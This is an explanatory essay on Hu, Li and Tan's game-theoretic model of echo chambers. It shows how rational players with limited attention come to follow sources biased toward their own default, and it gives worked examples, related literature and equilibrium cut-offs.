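# Echo chambers as equilibria of limited attention and biased sources

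## The question and the game that models it

An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly hear opinions they already hold. The Cambridge English Dictionary adds that their "existing views are reinforced and alternative ideas are seldom considered". In *Rationally Inattentive Echo Chambers*, the economists Hu, Li and Tan (2021) start from the dictionary's definition but not from the usual psychological explanation, which is that people enjoy agreement, dislike contradiction and reason their way to the conclusions they want.

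Suppose instead that people want only to make the right decision, and that they draw the correct conclusion from everything they hear. Would they still listen only to their own side? One would expect not, since the objections to a view ought to come from people who reject it. Someone who wants the truth and has an hour to spare should presumably spend it listening to them.

Two popular books suggested that selective attention might still produce echo chambers. In *Republic.com 2.0* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried that readers would each choose news to suit their own tastes, which he called the "Daily Me", and would then freely form like-minded enclaves. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser put more of the blame on software that filters what readers see without their noticing. In an interview, WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, Pariser described deliberately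 befriending conservatives on Facebook, then finding that they had disappeared from the feed because the links Pariser clicked were progressive. Neither author tried to prove that clear-headed people would also end up in echo chambers.

In a game built by Hu and colleagues, players who reason perfectly split into two camps whenever attention is scarce enough, preferences are strong enough or the population is large enough. Each camp attends only to its own side's source and its own members. Players choose their own side's source because, on the rare occasions when it contradicts them, it supplies the news that would change their decision.

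### Four ideas the game relies on

Updating means revising a probability after an observation. The correct method is Bayes's rule, which compares how likely the observation would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. If the claim starts at 50 percent and the observation is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the claim's probability rises to 75 percent.

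In economics, a game is a situation in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. A player's best response is the choice that gives that player the best result, given what the others are doing. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which everyone is playing a best response, so nobody gains by changing only their own choice. Players may still dislike the result. For example, drivers stuck on a crowded road may be in equilibrium if every side street is just as slow. Hu and colleagues use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which players also form their beliefs by Bayes's rule and correctly understand how the others behave.

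Rational inattention is the branch of economics that treats attention as scarce. Herbert Simon gave the reason in 1971 when he wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), describes a decision in two stages. A person first chooses what to attend to, knowing what the information will be used for, and then acts on the resulting beliefs. The person can still make mistakes, but has partly chosen which kind to risk.

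In its purest form, the theory lets people acquire any signal they like, with a penalty that rises with how much the signal tells them. In the game, each player divides attention among a short list of sources, with no penalty up to a fixed limit. Some of those sources are other players, which makes the choice strategic, because listening to another player is useful only if that player has paid attention to something.

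### The rules

Hu and colleagues illustrate the game with parents who must decide how to feed a baby. They can choose traditional spoon-feeding or baby-led weaning, in which the baby picks up solid food and feeds itself. One of the two is better for the child's development, and before anyone learns anything, each is equally likely to be the better one. The state represents which option is better, and equals −1 for spoon-feeding and +1 for baby-led weaning.

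All parents want the better method. They differ in what they would do if they had to decide in ignorance, and this preferred decision is a parent's default. Parents with the same default are of the same type. A correct decision costs nothing. Wrongly choosing the default costs β, a number between 0 and 1, and wrongly choosing the alternative costs 1. For a parent whose default is spoon-feeding, the losses are:

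| Decision | Spoon-feeding is better | Baby-led weaning is better |
|---|---|---|
| Spoon-feed (default) | 0 | β |
| Baby-led weaning (alternative) | 1 | 0 |

With only the even prior, the default has an expected loss of β/2 and the alternative an expected loss of 1/2, so the parent spoon-feeds. A lower β means a stronger preference for the default, so the parent needs stronger evidence to switch. This parent switches only once the probability that baby-led weaning is better exceeds 1/(1+β), which is two thirds when β is 0.5 and ten elevenths when β is 0.1.

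β can represent a household's tastes or habits. Hu and colleagues point out that it can also represent a difference of opinion, because a parent with loss β behaves exactly like one who minds both errors equally but initially assigns probability 1/(1+β) to the default being right. So the game covers people who start with different beliefs about the facts as well as people who only have different preferences.

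Information comes from two primary sources, which in this example are scientific experiments. Researchers in one experiment test the hypothesis that spoon-feeding is better. If it is not, they publish a conclusive rejection; otherwise, they have nothing to report. The other experiment tests baby-led weaning in the same way. Parents can follow either experiment directly, through pediatric journals, or hear of a result from other parents in an online group. A parent who might pass a result on is a secondary source.

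Every player has a bandwidth, τ, which is the total attention they can divide among these sources. Every source has a visibility, λ, which measures how effectively a unit of attention to it yields its message. Primary sources have a λ of 1. A parent who explains things well and answers questions promptly may have a λ above 1, while one who rarely posts may have a λ below 1. Players cannot change their own τ or λ.

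Play then runs as follows.

1. All players choose, at the same moment, how to divide their attention among the two primary sources and the other players. Chance settles the state.
2. The primary source that has a message sends it out. Each player who attends to that source receives the message or misses it, independently of everyone else.
3. Players who received the message pass it on, and each of the others may or may not pick it up from them, depending on how much attention they pay.
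4. Everyone updates and decides.

Information passes once from sources to players and then once between players. A parent can hear from a friend who read the journal, but not from a friend of a friend. The choice in the first step is simultaneous, but Hu and colleagues note that their analysis is unchanged if players first divide attention between the primary sources and turn to each other only after hearing nothing.

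### The chance of missing a message

A player who pays attention *a* to a source of visibility λ receives the source's message, if it has one, with probability 1 − exp(−λ*a*). This formula comes from the Poisson process, the standard model of events that occur at random at a steady rate. If we divide the attention into *n* equal slices, the player receives the message in each slice with probability about λ*a*/*n*. The probability of missing it in every slice is about (1 − λ*a*/*n*)^*n*, which approaches exp(−λ*a*) as *n* grows.

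One unit of attention to a primary source gives a 63 percent chance of catching its message, two units give 86 percent, and three give 95 percent. Each further unit removes 63 percent of the remaining risk of missing the message, so some risk remains however large the bandwidth. For example, a parent can read journals every evening for a month and still miss the paper that matters.

Even full attention to an experiment does not guarantee that its message arrives. If it did, hearing nothing would also reveal the state, so a parent could learn the state for certain from either experiment, and preferences would play no part in choosing between them. Because a message can always fail to arrive, every player has to plan for the case in which they hear nothing and may make the wrong decision.

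Friends lower the risk without removing it. Hu and colleagues call the chance that a message which a primary source has sent reaches a player by no route at all, direct or indirect, the disruption probability, *D*. Take two parents who both attend to the experiment that tests spoon-feeding and to each other. If the first pays attention *x*₁ to the experiment and *a* to the second, who pays *x*₂ to the experiment, then the first parent's disruption probability is

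*D* = exp(−*x*₁) × [exp(−*x*₂) + (1 − exp(−*x*₂)) × exp(−λ*a*)].

The factor in front of the brackets is the chance that the parent misses the result in the journal. The terms inside the brackets cover the two ways the friend can fail to help. The friend may also have missed the result, or may have seen it without the news reaching the parent. Each additional friend multiplies *D* by another bracket of the same form.

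Suppose both have a bandwidth of 2 and a visibility of 2, and each spends 1.5 on the experiment and 0.5 on the other person. The first factor is 0.22 and the bracket is 0.51, so the disruption probability is about 11 percent. It would be 13.5 percent for a parent who ignored the friend and spent all 2 units on the journal. Listening to the friend therefore helps modestly, and only because the friend also reads the journal.

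### Why silence is evidence

A parent who follows the test of spoon-feeding and hears nothing still learns something. Suppose 1,000 such parents each face a separate question of this kind, with a disruption probability of 0.2. In about 500 cases baby-led weaning is better, so the researchers publish, and the news reaches 400 of these parents and misses 100. In the other 500 cases spoon-feeding is better, so there is no result to publish and all 500 parents hear nothing. Spoon-feeding is therefore the right choice for 500 of the 600 parents who hear nothing, which means that hearing nothing raises its probability from one half to five sixths.

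In general, silence is certain if the default is right and has probability *D* if it is wrong, so Bayes's rule moves an even prior to 1/(1+*D*) in favour of the default. At a disruption probability of 11 percent, silence leaves the parent 90 percent sure that the default is right. A parent who paid no attention would hear nothing in either state, so *D* is 1 and the belief stays at one half. The belief also stays at one half if a parent without friends in the game splits attention evenly between the two experiments, because silence is then equally likely in both states.

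Silence is also the more common outcome. Its overall probability, (1+*D*)/2, is always above one half, so a player who follows a single source will usually become more confident in the answer that the source's silence favors. The average belief does not change, however, because frequent small shifts one way offset occasional large shifts the other way, so this is not indoctrination. Of the 1,000 parents, 600 end at five sixths and 400 end at zero, having learned that spoon-feeding is worse, and the average is still one half. *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2018), whose single-reader model Hu and colleagues extend to many players, makes the same point about news, that a source cannot systematically bias the beliefs of a Bayesian.

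The calculation is demanding for the players. To judge how much evidence an online group's silence provides, a parent must know how closely its members have been following the journals. Equilibrium assumes that parents know this. A real parent who overestimates how closely the group follows the journals will treat its silence as stronger evidence than it is, and the game doesn't allow for this error.

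### What a "biased" source is

Hu and colleagues, following Che and Mierendorff, name a source's bias after the direction in which belief moves when the source publishes nothing. For example, the experiment that tests spoon-feeding can only publish evidence against spoon-feeding, but it counts as biased toward spoon-feeding because on most days it publishes nothing and its followers grow more confident that spoon-feeding is fine. A player's own-biased source is the primary source biased toward the player's default, so it is the only source that can refute that default.

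The label makes more sense for newspapers. In a second example from Hu and colleagues, voters choose between a Democratic and a Republican candidate, and the state is which candidate is of higher quality. A liberal outlet favours the Democrat by default, so readers learn almost nothing when it does. In the model, this routine coverage counts as silence. If the Republican is the better candidate, the outlet may say so, and that endorsement is informative. For a voter who leans Democratic, the liberal outlet is the own-biased source, and it is worth following because only news in the Republican's favour can change the voter's choice.

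There is some evidence that readers treat endorsements in this way. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, used daily surveys from the American presidential campaigns of 2000 and 2004 to compare the voting intentions of a newspaper's readers before and after it published its endorsement. They estimated each paper's leaning from its owners and its readers' earlier preferences. By those estimates, the *New York Times* was 90 percent likely to endorse the Democrat in 2000, and its endorsement persuaded less than 1 percent of its readers. The most surprising endorsements that year, in the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times*, persuaded about 3 percent of those papers' readers.

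The direction of the effect fits the model, but its size suggests that real messages persuade less than the model assumes. A message in the game is proof, so everyone who receives it knows the state. An endorsement that wins over three readers in a hundred is much weaker than proof. The estimate also loses statistical significance when Knight and Chiang infer a paper's leaning from everyone in its local market instead of from its actual readers.

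The definition also departs from the dictionary's sense of an echo chamber, in which members repeat a shared opinion to one another. In this game, members hear from their source and their friends either nothing of consequence or proof that they are wrong, and the long stretches of nothing reinforce their views.

### What the game leaves out

Each primary source does nothing except send its one message when the corresponding state is true. The sources have no aims, so no editor slants the coverage to gain readers or swing an election, and no researcher buries a result.

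Messages in the game cannot be false, and players who have one pass it on automatically to whoever is listening, including players of the other type. They would have little reason to do otherwise, since each player's loss depends only on the state and on that player's own decision. A voter in the game suffers from having voted for the worse candidate, whoever wins, and so gains nothing by misleading the neighbours. Readers who think political talk is mostly an attempt to persuade will find honest, automatic sharing the hardest assumption to accept. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that other rational models of echo chambers start from strategic communication. Some study cheap talk, meaning statements that nobody can check and that don't themselves affect anyone's payoff, and others study senders who design information to persuade.

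Each player's visibility in the game is a fixed number, and no platform decides what anyone sees. Players know exactly what they are ignoring. The model is therefore closer to Sunstein's account, in which readers choose their own "Daily Me", than to Pariser's, in which the filter is invisible to them.

The game also leaves out repeated conversation. News travels at most two steps, nobody replies, and no one hears a rumour come back and mistakes it for new confirmation. The effects of discussion were a large part of Sunstein's case. His article *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization* describes a 2005 experiment that put about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs into like-minded groups of five or six to discuss civil unions, affirmative action and a climate treaty. After 15 minutes, members of almost every group held more extreme views than before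 and disagreed less among themselves. The experimenters had formed those groups, whereas the game of Hu and colleagues models the earlier step, in which people choose whom to listen to.

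## Why one player prefers a source biased toward his own side

Suppose a parent spoon-feeds by default, has no online group to turn to, and can only divide a bandwidth of τ between the two experiments. Hu and colleagues find the best division by working backwards from the moment when nothing has arrived from either experiment and the parent must still decide.

Information has value only if it can change the decision. Suppose the parent plans to spoon-feed if no proof arrives. Only proof that spoon-feeding is worse would change that plan, so the parent should give all their attention to the own-biased source, the only one that can provide that proof. A parent who plans to try baby-led weaning if no proof arrives needs only the opposite proof, and should give all their attention to the other source. Each plan therefore has a use for just one source, and the parent only has to compare the two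 plans.

### What each plan costs

A parent with no information chooses the default and expects to lose β/2. A parent who follows the own-biased source and spoon-feeds after silence makes a mistake only if spoon-feeding is worse and the news of this fails to arrive. Spoon-feeding is worse with probability 1/2, and the news then fails to arrive with probability exp(−τ). The mistake costs β, so the expected loss is (β/2)exp(−τ). A parent who follows the opposite source and chooses the alternative after silence makes a mistake equally often, but each mistake costs 1, so the expected loss is (1/2)exp(−τ).

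With β = 0.8 and τ = 2, the options compare as follows:

| Attention | Decision after silence | Expected loss | Value | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Default | β/2 | 0.400 | 50% |
| All on the own-biased source | Default | (β/2)exp(−τ) | 0.054 | 6.8% |
| All on the opposite source | Alternative | (1/2)exp(−τ) | 0.068 | 6.8% |
| Split evenly | Default | (β/2)exp(−τ/2) | 0.147 | 18.4% |

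Splitting attention evenly between the two sources is worse than giving it all to either one. If the balanced parent hears nothing, the silence is uninformative and the parent chooses the default, so the unit of attention given to the opposite source did not improve the decision. The balanced parent is still more likely to learn the truth for certain, doing so 63 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a parent who gives full attention to the own-biased source. But in many of those cases the default was right anyway.

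Other mixtures don't help. This parent's expected loss is highest, at 0.165, with 0.89 units on the own-biased source and 1.11 on the opposite one, and it falls steadily toward either extreme.

Here the player gains much more from specialising than from choosing the source biased toward his own side. Moving from an even split to either source cuts his loss by more than half, while choosing the own-biased source over the opposite one lowers it by only another 0.014. In general, the loss with the own-biased source is β times the loss with the opposite one, so the advantage nearly disappears as β approaches 1.

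The opposite source can be worthless to a player with a strong preference. At β = 0.1, the parent needs to be about 91 percent sure before switching, but silence after two full units of attention to the opposite source makes the parent only 88 percent sure. The parent would therefore spoon-feed no matter what that source did. Insisting on the alternative after silence would give an expected loss of 0.068, compared with 0.05 from ignoring both experiments.

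### The same choice as a difference of belief

Much of the earlier work on biased sources is about people with different beliefs, but a preference of β amounts to a prior of 1/(1+β) on the default state. If the parent instead loses 1 from either mistake and has a prior of *q* that the default is right, the own-biased source leaves an expected loss of (1−*q*)exp(−τ), and the opposite source leaves *q* exp(−τ). The first loss is β times the second, as before, when (1−*q*)/*q* = β, which gives *q* = 1/(1+β).

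When β = 0.8, the prior is 0.556. The loss becomes 0.444 with no information, 0.060 with the own-biased source and 0.075 with the opposite source. Each loss is 1.11 times its earlier value, so the ranking stays the same.

The equivalence holds only in static settings, where attention is fixed in advance and only the decision carries a loss. Suppose instead that reading time also carries a loss, and that the parent reads the own-biased source until news arrives or two units of time have passed. A parent with an even prior expects to read for 1.43 units, and one with a prior of 0.556 expects to read for 1.50, because the second parent thinks refuting news is less likely to come. The second parent's expected reading time is 4 percent higher, but the expected losses from mistakes are 11 percent higher. The two parents may therefore stop at different times or choose different sources.

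An outsider may judge the same behavior differently depending on whether it comes from readers' priors or their preferences. In *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, a survey of economic models of the news, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) point out that readers with different priors about the same fact can't all be right, so giving them the bias they want may serve them badly. Readers who differ only in their preferences make no such mistake.

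### Biased advisers and coarse advice

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert argued that, under some reasonable conditions, a rational decision maker should seek advice that leans the same way he does. His argument did not assume that biased advice is easier to get or pleasant in itself. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied it to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers that a neutral adviser could not reveal.

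For example, suppose a leader is 80 percent sure that a military intervention is right, and considers intervening wrongly as bad as wrongly staying out. A neutral adviser gives the correct recommendation three times in four. If this adviser opposes the intervention, the leader is still 57 percent sure that it is right and goes ahead, so the advice cannot change the decision. A hawkish adviser supports 98 percent of the interventions that are right and half of those that are wrong. If the hawk opposes the intervention, the leader's confidence falls to 14 percent and the leader does not intervene. Consulting the hawk reduces the chance of a mistake from 20 percent to under 12 percent.

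Neither adviser in this example offers proof, and the hawk is occasionally wrong to object. The case for a like-minded adviser therefore requires an objection strong enough to overturn the leader's opinion, but not conclusive messages like those in Hu and colleagues' paper.

Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, gives a reason to prefer like-minded advisers: advice is coarse. An adviser may have studied a question in detail but pass on only a yes or a no, and how useful that answer is depends on where the adviser draws the line. Someone reluctant to have an operation learns little from a surgeon who recommends surgery at the first symptom, but a lot from one who rarely recommends it. Gentzkow and colleagues describe following such advice as delegation. The person in effect hands the decision to the adviser, and so wants one who would draw the line in the same place.

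Suen also found that, over time, like-minded advice usually agrees with the person who asked for it, which strengthens the original belief and prolongs learning. If advice is costly, the person may stop asking while still wrong, and the bias becomes permanent. In the game of Hu and colleagues, players also prefer like-minded sources, but they cannot get stuck in this way because there is only one round and attention has no cost within the bandwidth.

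### One reader with one chance to read

Che and Mierendorff begin with a reader who can consult one source once before choosing between two actions. The reader gains 1 from a correct choice and loses 1 from a wrong one. In their numerical example, if a source's message is true, the source delivers it with probability 0.85, and consulting the source lowers the reader's payoff by 0.125.

A reader who is 70 percent sure that the right-wing candidate is better, and who votes without reading, makes a mistake 30 percent of the time. Reading the right-biased source reduces this to 4.5 percent. The left-biased source reduces it only to 10.5 percent, because readers who use it must vote for the candidate they think is probably worse whenever there is no news. Che and Mierendorff call this the "wrong default". A reader who is more than about 93 percent sure doesn't read at all, because the chance of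 avoiding a mistake no longer justifies reading. In the game of Hu and colleagues, by contrast, even players with extreme preferences use their whole bandwidth.

The reader would do no better with both sources. Che and Mierendorff check this with an imaginary source that proves which candidate is better with probability 0.85 and is otherwise silent. This source is more informative than either biased source, but the reader would vote for the right-wing candidate after proof in that candidate's favour and after silence, as with the right-biased source alone, and would still be wrong 4.5 percent of the time.

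To apply this to the media, Che and Mierendorff treat an outlet as a filter that turns detailed evidence into one of two messages. Suppose the evidence adds up to a score, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if the left-wing candidate is better, and anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4 if the right-wing candidate is. A score below 0.4 proves that the left-wing candidate is better, a score above 1 proves that the right-wing candidate is, and a score in between proves neither. A right-wing outlet endorses the left-wing candidate only if the score is below 0.4, a centrist outlet if it is below 0.7, and a left-wing outlet if it is anywhere up to 1.

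A voter who is 60 percent sure that the right-wing candidate is better, and who considers both possible mistakes equally bad, will pick the wrong candidate 24 percent of the time with the right-wing outlet, 30 percent with the centrist one and 36 percent with the left-wing one. Che and Mierendorff prove that with evidence of this kind, no moderate outlet beats the better of the two extreme ones. So a rational voter with even a mild leaning will choose a strongly partisan outlet.

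### How far the result depends on the assumptions

That last step depends on all-or-nothing evidence. Gentzkow and colleagues use evidence that follows a bell curve, so its strength varies gradually. Suppose a neutral outlet with such evidence endorses the better candidate 75 percent of the time. The best outlet for the same 60-percent voter endorses the right-wing candidate 84 percent of the time when that candidate is better, and the left-wing candidate 65 percent of the time when the left-wing candidate is better. The voter is wrong 24.1 percent of the time with this outlet, compared with 25 percent with the neutral one. The voter still prefers a source that leans the same way, but only a slightly biased one, and gains little from it.

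The even prior is only a convenience, since with any other prior the same comparison favours the source that can show that the player's uninformed choice is wrong. Equal visibility does matter, because a parent with β = 0.8 and τ = 2 would switch to the opposite experiment if its visibility rose from 1 to just over 1.11. The single decision date matters too, because Che and Mierendorff find that readers with moderate beliefs and time to keep reading may start with the opposite side.

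The assumption about what "biased" means is more awkward. Gentzkow and colleagues count an outlet as biased to the right if it is more likely to hide the right-wing party's scandals. But a voter who plans to vote for that party needs to hear about those scandals, so he should read the left-wing outlet. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) distinguish bias by commission, where a signal may be false, from bias by omission, where a source may fail to send a signal that would reveal the truth. In their laboratory experiment, described in Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Social Sciences Seminar*, the kind of bias determines whether people should consult sources biased toward their prior beliefs or against them.

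The mathematics shows only that a player wants the source that can refute the default. This explains echo chambers if friendly outlets publish damaging news once they have proof of it. If they bury such news, rational readers should get it from the other side. Gentzkow and colleagues argue that rational readers would desert an outlet that withheld useful news, so an outlet interested only in profit would publish it. An owner with political aims might accept the loss of readers.

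### Why this is not confirmation bias

Confirmation bias here means seeking agreement for its own sake. Gentzkow and colleagues model it as a "psychological utility", the pleasure readers take in news slanted toward their own views, whether or not it helps them decide. If this pleasure is strong enough, readers will prefer an outlet that distorts the facts to one that reports them accurately, which a reader who wants only to decide well would never do.

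Readers who care only about making the right decision can be hard to tell apart from readers who enjoy agreement. Burke (2008), in *Primetime Spin*, models rational people of the first kind who still get all their news from the source most likely to confirm their beliefs, as if they enjoyed agreement. Both motives may also operate at once. In experiments with American voters, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, estimate that concern for accuracy and the wish for confirmation are about equally important.

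The motives favor different sources when proof against the default is possible. The parent with a bandwidth of 2 who follows the own-biased source has a 43 percent chance of learning that the default is wrong, and no chance of proof that it is right. Someone who couldn't bear to lose an argument would do better with the opposite source, which can prove the default right but never wrong.

### When other news will arrive anyway

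So far the parent has heard only from sources the parent chose to follow. Lorenzo and Richter (2024) study readers who also expect information they did not seek, such as news that others share, and find that this expectation changes which bias is best.

Suppose a neighbour follows the opposite experiment and, if spoon-feeding is better, tells the parent so with probability *f*, independently of what the parent reads. This doesn't help a parent who will spoon-feed after silence. But for a parent who follows the opposite source and plans to switch after silence, it reduces the expected loss to ((1−*f*)/2)exp(−τ), which is less than the own-biased loss of (β/2)exp(−τ) when *f* exceeds 1−β.

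At β = 0.8, the parent is indifferent between the two sources when the chance of hearing from the neighbour is 20 percent. If the chance is higher, the parent should switch from the own-biased source to the experiment the neighbour follows. At β = 0.1, the parent should switch only if the neighbour is more than 90 percent likely to pass on the news.

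## When echo chambers are the equilibrium

A parent who hears from nobody else does best with the own-biased source. When parents can also listen to one another, each parent's best source depends on what the others read, and a parent may do better with the opposite-biased source if most of the others read it.

### Why players form closed groups

In a pure-strategy equilibrium, nobody chooses at random, so every player has a definite plan for what to do if no message arrives. Hu and colleagues prove that in any such equilibrium, these plans determine who can be worth listening to.

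As with a single reader, a parent who plans to spoon-feed if no news arrives ignores the test of baby-led weaning, because only proof against spoon-feeding could change that plan. Parents who plan to try baby-led weaning if no news arrives likewise ignore the test of spoon-feeding. They never learn its result first-hand, and news passes between players only once, so they can never pass it on. A parent who plans to spoon-feed therefore has no reason to listen to them.

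The only sources left are one experiment and the other parents who have the same plan. The same holds on the other side, so society divides into at most two chambers, each made up of players who attend only to one primary source and to each other. There is only one chamber if everybody has the same plan. The argument doesn't require players to have equal bandwidth, visibility or preferences.

It also doesn't show that the members of a chamber have the same default. They share a plan for what to do after silence, but some of them may plan to act against their own default because the people in that chamber are better informed.

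### What a peer is worth

To see when this happens, compare a small amount of attention given to the primary source with the same amount given to a peer. The peer is λ times as visible, but is useful only if he has the message. If he pays *x* units of attention to the source, he has it with probability 1 − exp(−*x*). He is therefore worth listening to only if λ(1 − exp(−*x*)) is greater than 1, which means that *x* must exceed the threshold

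φ(λ) = log(λ/(λ−1)),

where log is the natural logarithm. With a visibility of 2, a peer must be more than 50 percent likely to have the message, which takes 0.693 units of reading. If his visibility is 1 or less, no amount of reading makes him a better source than the original.

Above the threshold, a listener who still reads the primary source gives the peer

*h*(*x*, λ) = (1/λ) log[(λ−1)(exp(*x*)−1)]

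units of attention. More would be wasteful, because by then the main remaining risk is that the peer has missed the message too.

Each extra unit of attention to the primary source divides the disruption probability by *e*, about 2.72. A convenient measure of a peer's value is therefore the extra attention to the source that would reduce this probability as much as the peer does. For a peer who gives the source *x* units of attention, this value is *x* − φ(λ) − *h*(*x*, λ).

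Choosing the default after silence multiplies the expected loss by β, which is equivalent to adding −log β units of bandwidth. This is 0.22 units when β is 0.8 and 2.3 units when β is 0.1. A player will act against his default only if the peers he gains by doing so are worth more than this much bandwidth.

### Alice and Bob

*A Rational Inattention Theory of Echo Chamber* (Hu, Li and Tan, 2023), an earlier draft of the paper, illustrates the temptation with one player of each type, Alice and Bob. If both have a bandwidth of 2, a visibility of 2 and a β of 0.8, and each reads only the own-biased source, Alice's expected loss is 0.054.

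Bob gives his source his full attention, so he has an 86 percent chance of receiving any message it sends. If Alice joins him, she should give 0.93 units to Bob and 1.07 to his source. Bob is then worth 0.38 units of bandwidth to her, more than the 0.22 she gives up by abandoning her default, so her expected loss falls to 0.046.

But Bob can then listen to Alice, so he reads less himself. If they form a chamber, each gives 1.43 units of attention to the shared source and 0.57 to the other person. Bob is then worth only 0.16 units to Alice, her expected loss is 0.058, and she would rather return to her own source. Bob would then go back to reading full-time, and she would want to join him again. For this pair, no pure equilibrium exists when β is between 0.684 and 0.855.

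### Equal numbers on both sides

Hu and colleagues' main result is about a symmetric society with *N* ≥ 2 players of each type, all with the same β, τ and λ. They assume that λ > 1 and τ > φ(λ), because otherwise nobody would ever listen to a peer.

In a chamber of *n* members, everyone then behaves identically. Each gives *x*(*n*) units of attention to the primary source and *h*(*x*(*n*), λ) to each of the *n* − 1 peers, where *x*(*n*) is the amount that exactly uses up the bandwidth:

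*x*(*n*) + (*n*−1)*h*(*x*(*n*), λ) = τ.

The gain from each peer, in units of bandwidth, is

ξ(*n*) = *x*(*n*) − φ(λ) − *h*(*x*(*n*), λ).

A member is therefore as likely to miss the message as a solitary reader with a bandwidth of τ + (*n*−1)ξ(*n*).

Players of the same type must be in the same chamber. Suppose two parents who both prefer spoon-feeding were in different chambers. If one joined the other's chamber and adopted the other's plan, he would have all of the other parent's peers, plus that parent. Since they have the same preferences, he would end up better off than the other parent had been, so a parent who started out no better off than the other would gain by moving. The two types also cannot each occupy the chamber that goes against their default, because anyone who switched chambers would gain a peer and the right to act on his default.

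Only two forms of pure equilibrium remain. In an echo-chamber equilibrium, each type follows its own-biased source. In a one-sided-attention equilibrium, everyone follows the same source, and one of the types acts against its default when it hears nothing. This mixes the two types, but no one gets balanced news because they all rely on one source.

A member of an echo chamber has *N* − 1 peers and would have *N* on the other side. By crossing over, he would gain one peer, worth ξ(*N*), and lose the advantage of his default, worth −log β. Echo chambers are therefore an equilibrium if

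log β ≤ −ξ(*N*).

Under one-sided attention, the players who might leave are those acting against their default. Anyone who did so would recover the advantage of the default but would be alone with the own-biased source, having lost all 2*N* − 1 peers. Nobody leaves if

log β ≥ −(2*N*−1)ξ(2*N*).

Echo chambers are an equilibrium only if one additional peer is not attractive enough to make a player deviate, while one-sided attention depends on the combined value of all of a player's peers.

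### A worked case

Let visibility and bandwidth both be 2. In a chamber of two, *x*(2) solves *x* + ½ log(exp(*x*) − 1) = 2, so *x*(2) = 1.425. Each member then gives the other 0.575 units, so ξ(2) = 1.425 − 0.693 − 0.575 = 0.157. With two players of each type, echo chambers are an equilibrium if β is at most exp(−0.157), or 0.855.

Hu and colleagues report the cut-offs for two and three players of each type. The same formulas give the rows for four and ten.

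| Players of each type | Echo chambers | One-sided attention | Range between the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | β ≤ 0.855 | β ≥ 0.864 | No pure equilibrium |
| 3 | β ≤ 0.922 | β ≥ 0.893 | Both |
| 4 | β ≤ 0.952 | β ≥ 0.913 | Both |
| 10 | β ≤ 0.992 | β ≥ 0.960 | Both |

The small gap in the first row has the same cause as Alice's indecision. At a β of 0.86, acting on the default is worth 0.151 units. One extra peer in the other chamber is worth 0.157, so a player leaves the echo chambers. But if all four players gather around one source, each reads less, and the three peers together are worth only 0.146 units, so a player leaves that arrangement too.

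When β is 0.9, one-sided attention is the only pure equilibrium with two players of each type. With three of each type, echo chambers are also a pure equilibrium, and with four they are the only one. In the case of three, the theory does not determine which form will occur, because the same six people could split into two camps or all follow one source, depending on what they expect of each other.

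Most of the uncertainty in the table concerns players who are close to indifferent. If β is 0.8, a parent need be only 56 percent sure of the alternative to switch, but echo chambers are still the only pure equilibrium in every row.

### Three routes to a unique equilibrium

The central theorem in the paper states that in a symmetric society, echo chambers eventually become the only equilibrium if any one of three things happens while everything else stays fixed:

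- preferences for the default become strong enough (β falls toward 0);
- bandwidth falls close enough to the threshold φ(λ), or visibility falls until the threshold has risen almost to the bandwidth;
- the population becomes large enough.

Strong preferences are the simplest case. Even if a peer always had the message, a player who gave that peer his entire bandwidth would still miss it with probability exp(−λτ), so peers are never worth more than (λ−1)τ extra units of bandwidth. If acting on the default is worth more than that, which is true when β is below exp(−(λ−1)τ), every player sticks with the default whatever the others do. When visibility and bandwidth are both 2, this guarantees echo chambers for any β below 0.135. This bound is very conservative, since the table shows that two players of each type form echo chambers at a β as high as 0.855.

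Scarce bandwidth makes peers uninformative. A player can read at most τ units, so he can exceed the threshold φ(λ) by at most τ − φ(λ). A peer close to the threshold is barely better than the primary source and merits little attention. His value depends on the product of this small advantage and the small amount of attention he receives, so it shrinks with the square of τ − φ(λ). With a visibility of 2, reducing the bandwidth from 2 to 0.8 raises the cut-off for one-sided attention among four players from 0.864 to 0.999. If bandwidth falls below the threshold, players ignore each other and each reads only the own-biased source.

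A large population has a similar effect for a different reason. A chamber of 100 has many potential sources of news, but its members rely on each other and read the primary source less. With visibility and bandwidth still at 2, each member gives the primary source only 0.706 units of attention, barely above the threshold of 0.693, and so has about a 51 percent chance of having the message. Because peers are twice as visible as the source, the first moment of attention to a peer is about 1.3 percent more productive than reading the source directly.

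That advantage falls to zero as the attention a member gives a peer rises to 0.013 units, so it averages about half of 1.3 percent. Each peer is therefore worth roughly 0.000085 units of bandwidth, and all 99 together are worth 0.0085. In general, the advantage and the attention paid to each peer both shrink like 1/*n*, so the value of one peer shrinks like 1/*n*² and the total value of all *n* − 1 peers shrinks like 1/*n*. For large chambers, this total is approximately (λ−1)(τ−φ(λ))²/(2*n*).

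The value of the default does not shrink, so it eventually outweighs everything the other side's members can offer. At a β of 0.99, with visibility and bandwidth of 2, it takes only a little over 40 players of each type for one-sided attention to stop being an equilibrium.

As a result, members of a large echo chamber gain almost nothing from one another. In the chamber of 100, each member spends 1.29 of their 2 units of attention on the other members, but this lowers their chance of missing the message only from 13.5 to 13.4 percent. Members stay with their own side because of the default, and adding more of them eventually makes everyone slightly worse off.

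### Random choices and unequal groups

The table covers only pure equilibria, but players might also choose at random between the two plans. A standard existence theorem implies that an equilibrium of this kind must exist where the first row has a gap. To claim that echo chambers are the only equilibrium, Hu and colleagues therefore have to rule out randomised equilibria as well.

A player randomises only if both plans give the same expected loss. The benefit of better-informed company under the plan that goes against the default must then equal −log β. No company can provide that much benefit when preferences are very strong, and nobody reads enough to provide it when bandwidth is close to the threshold.

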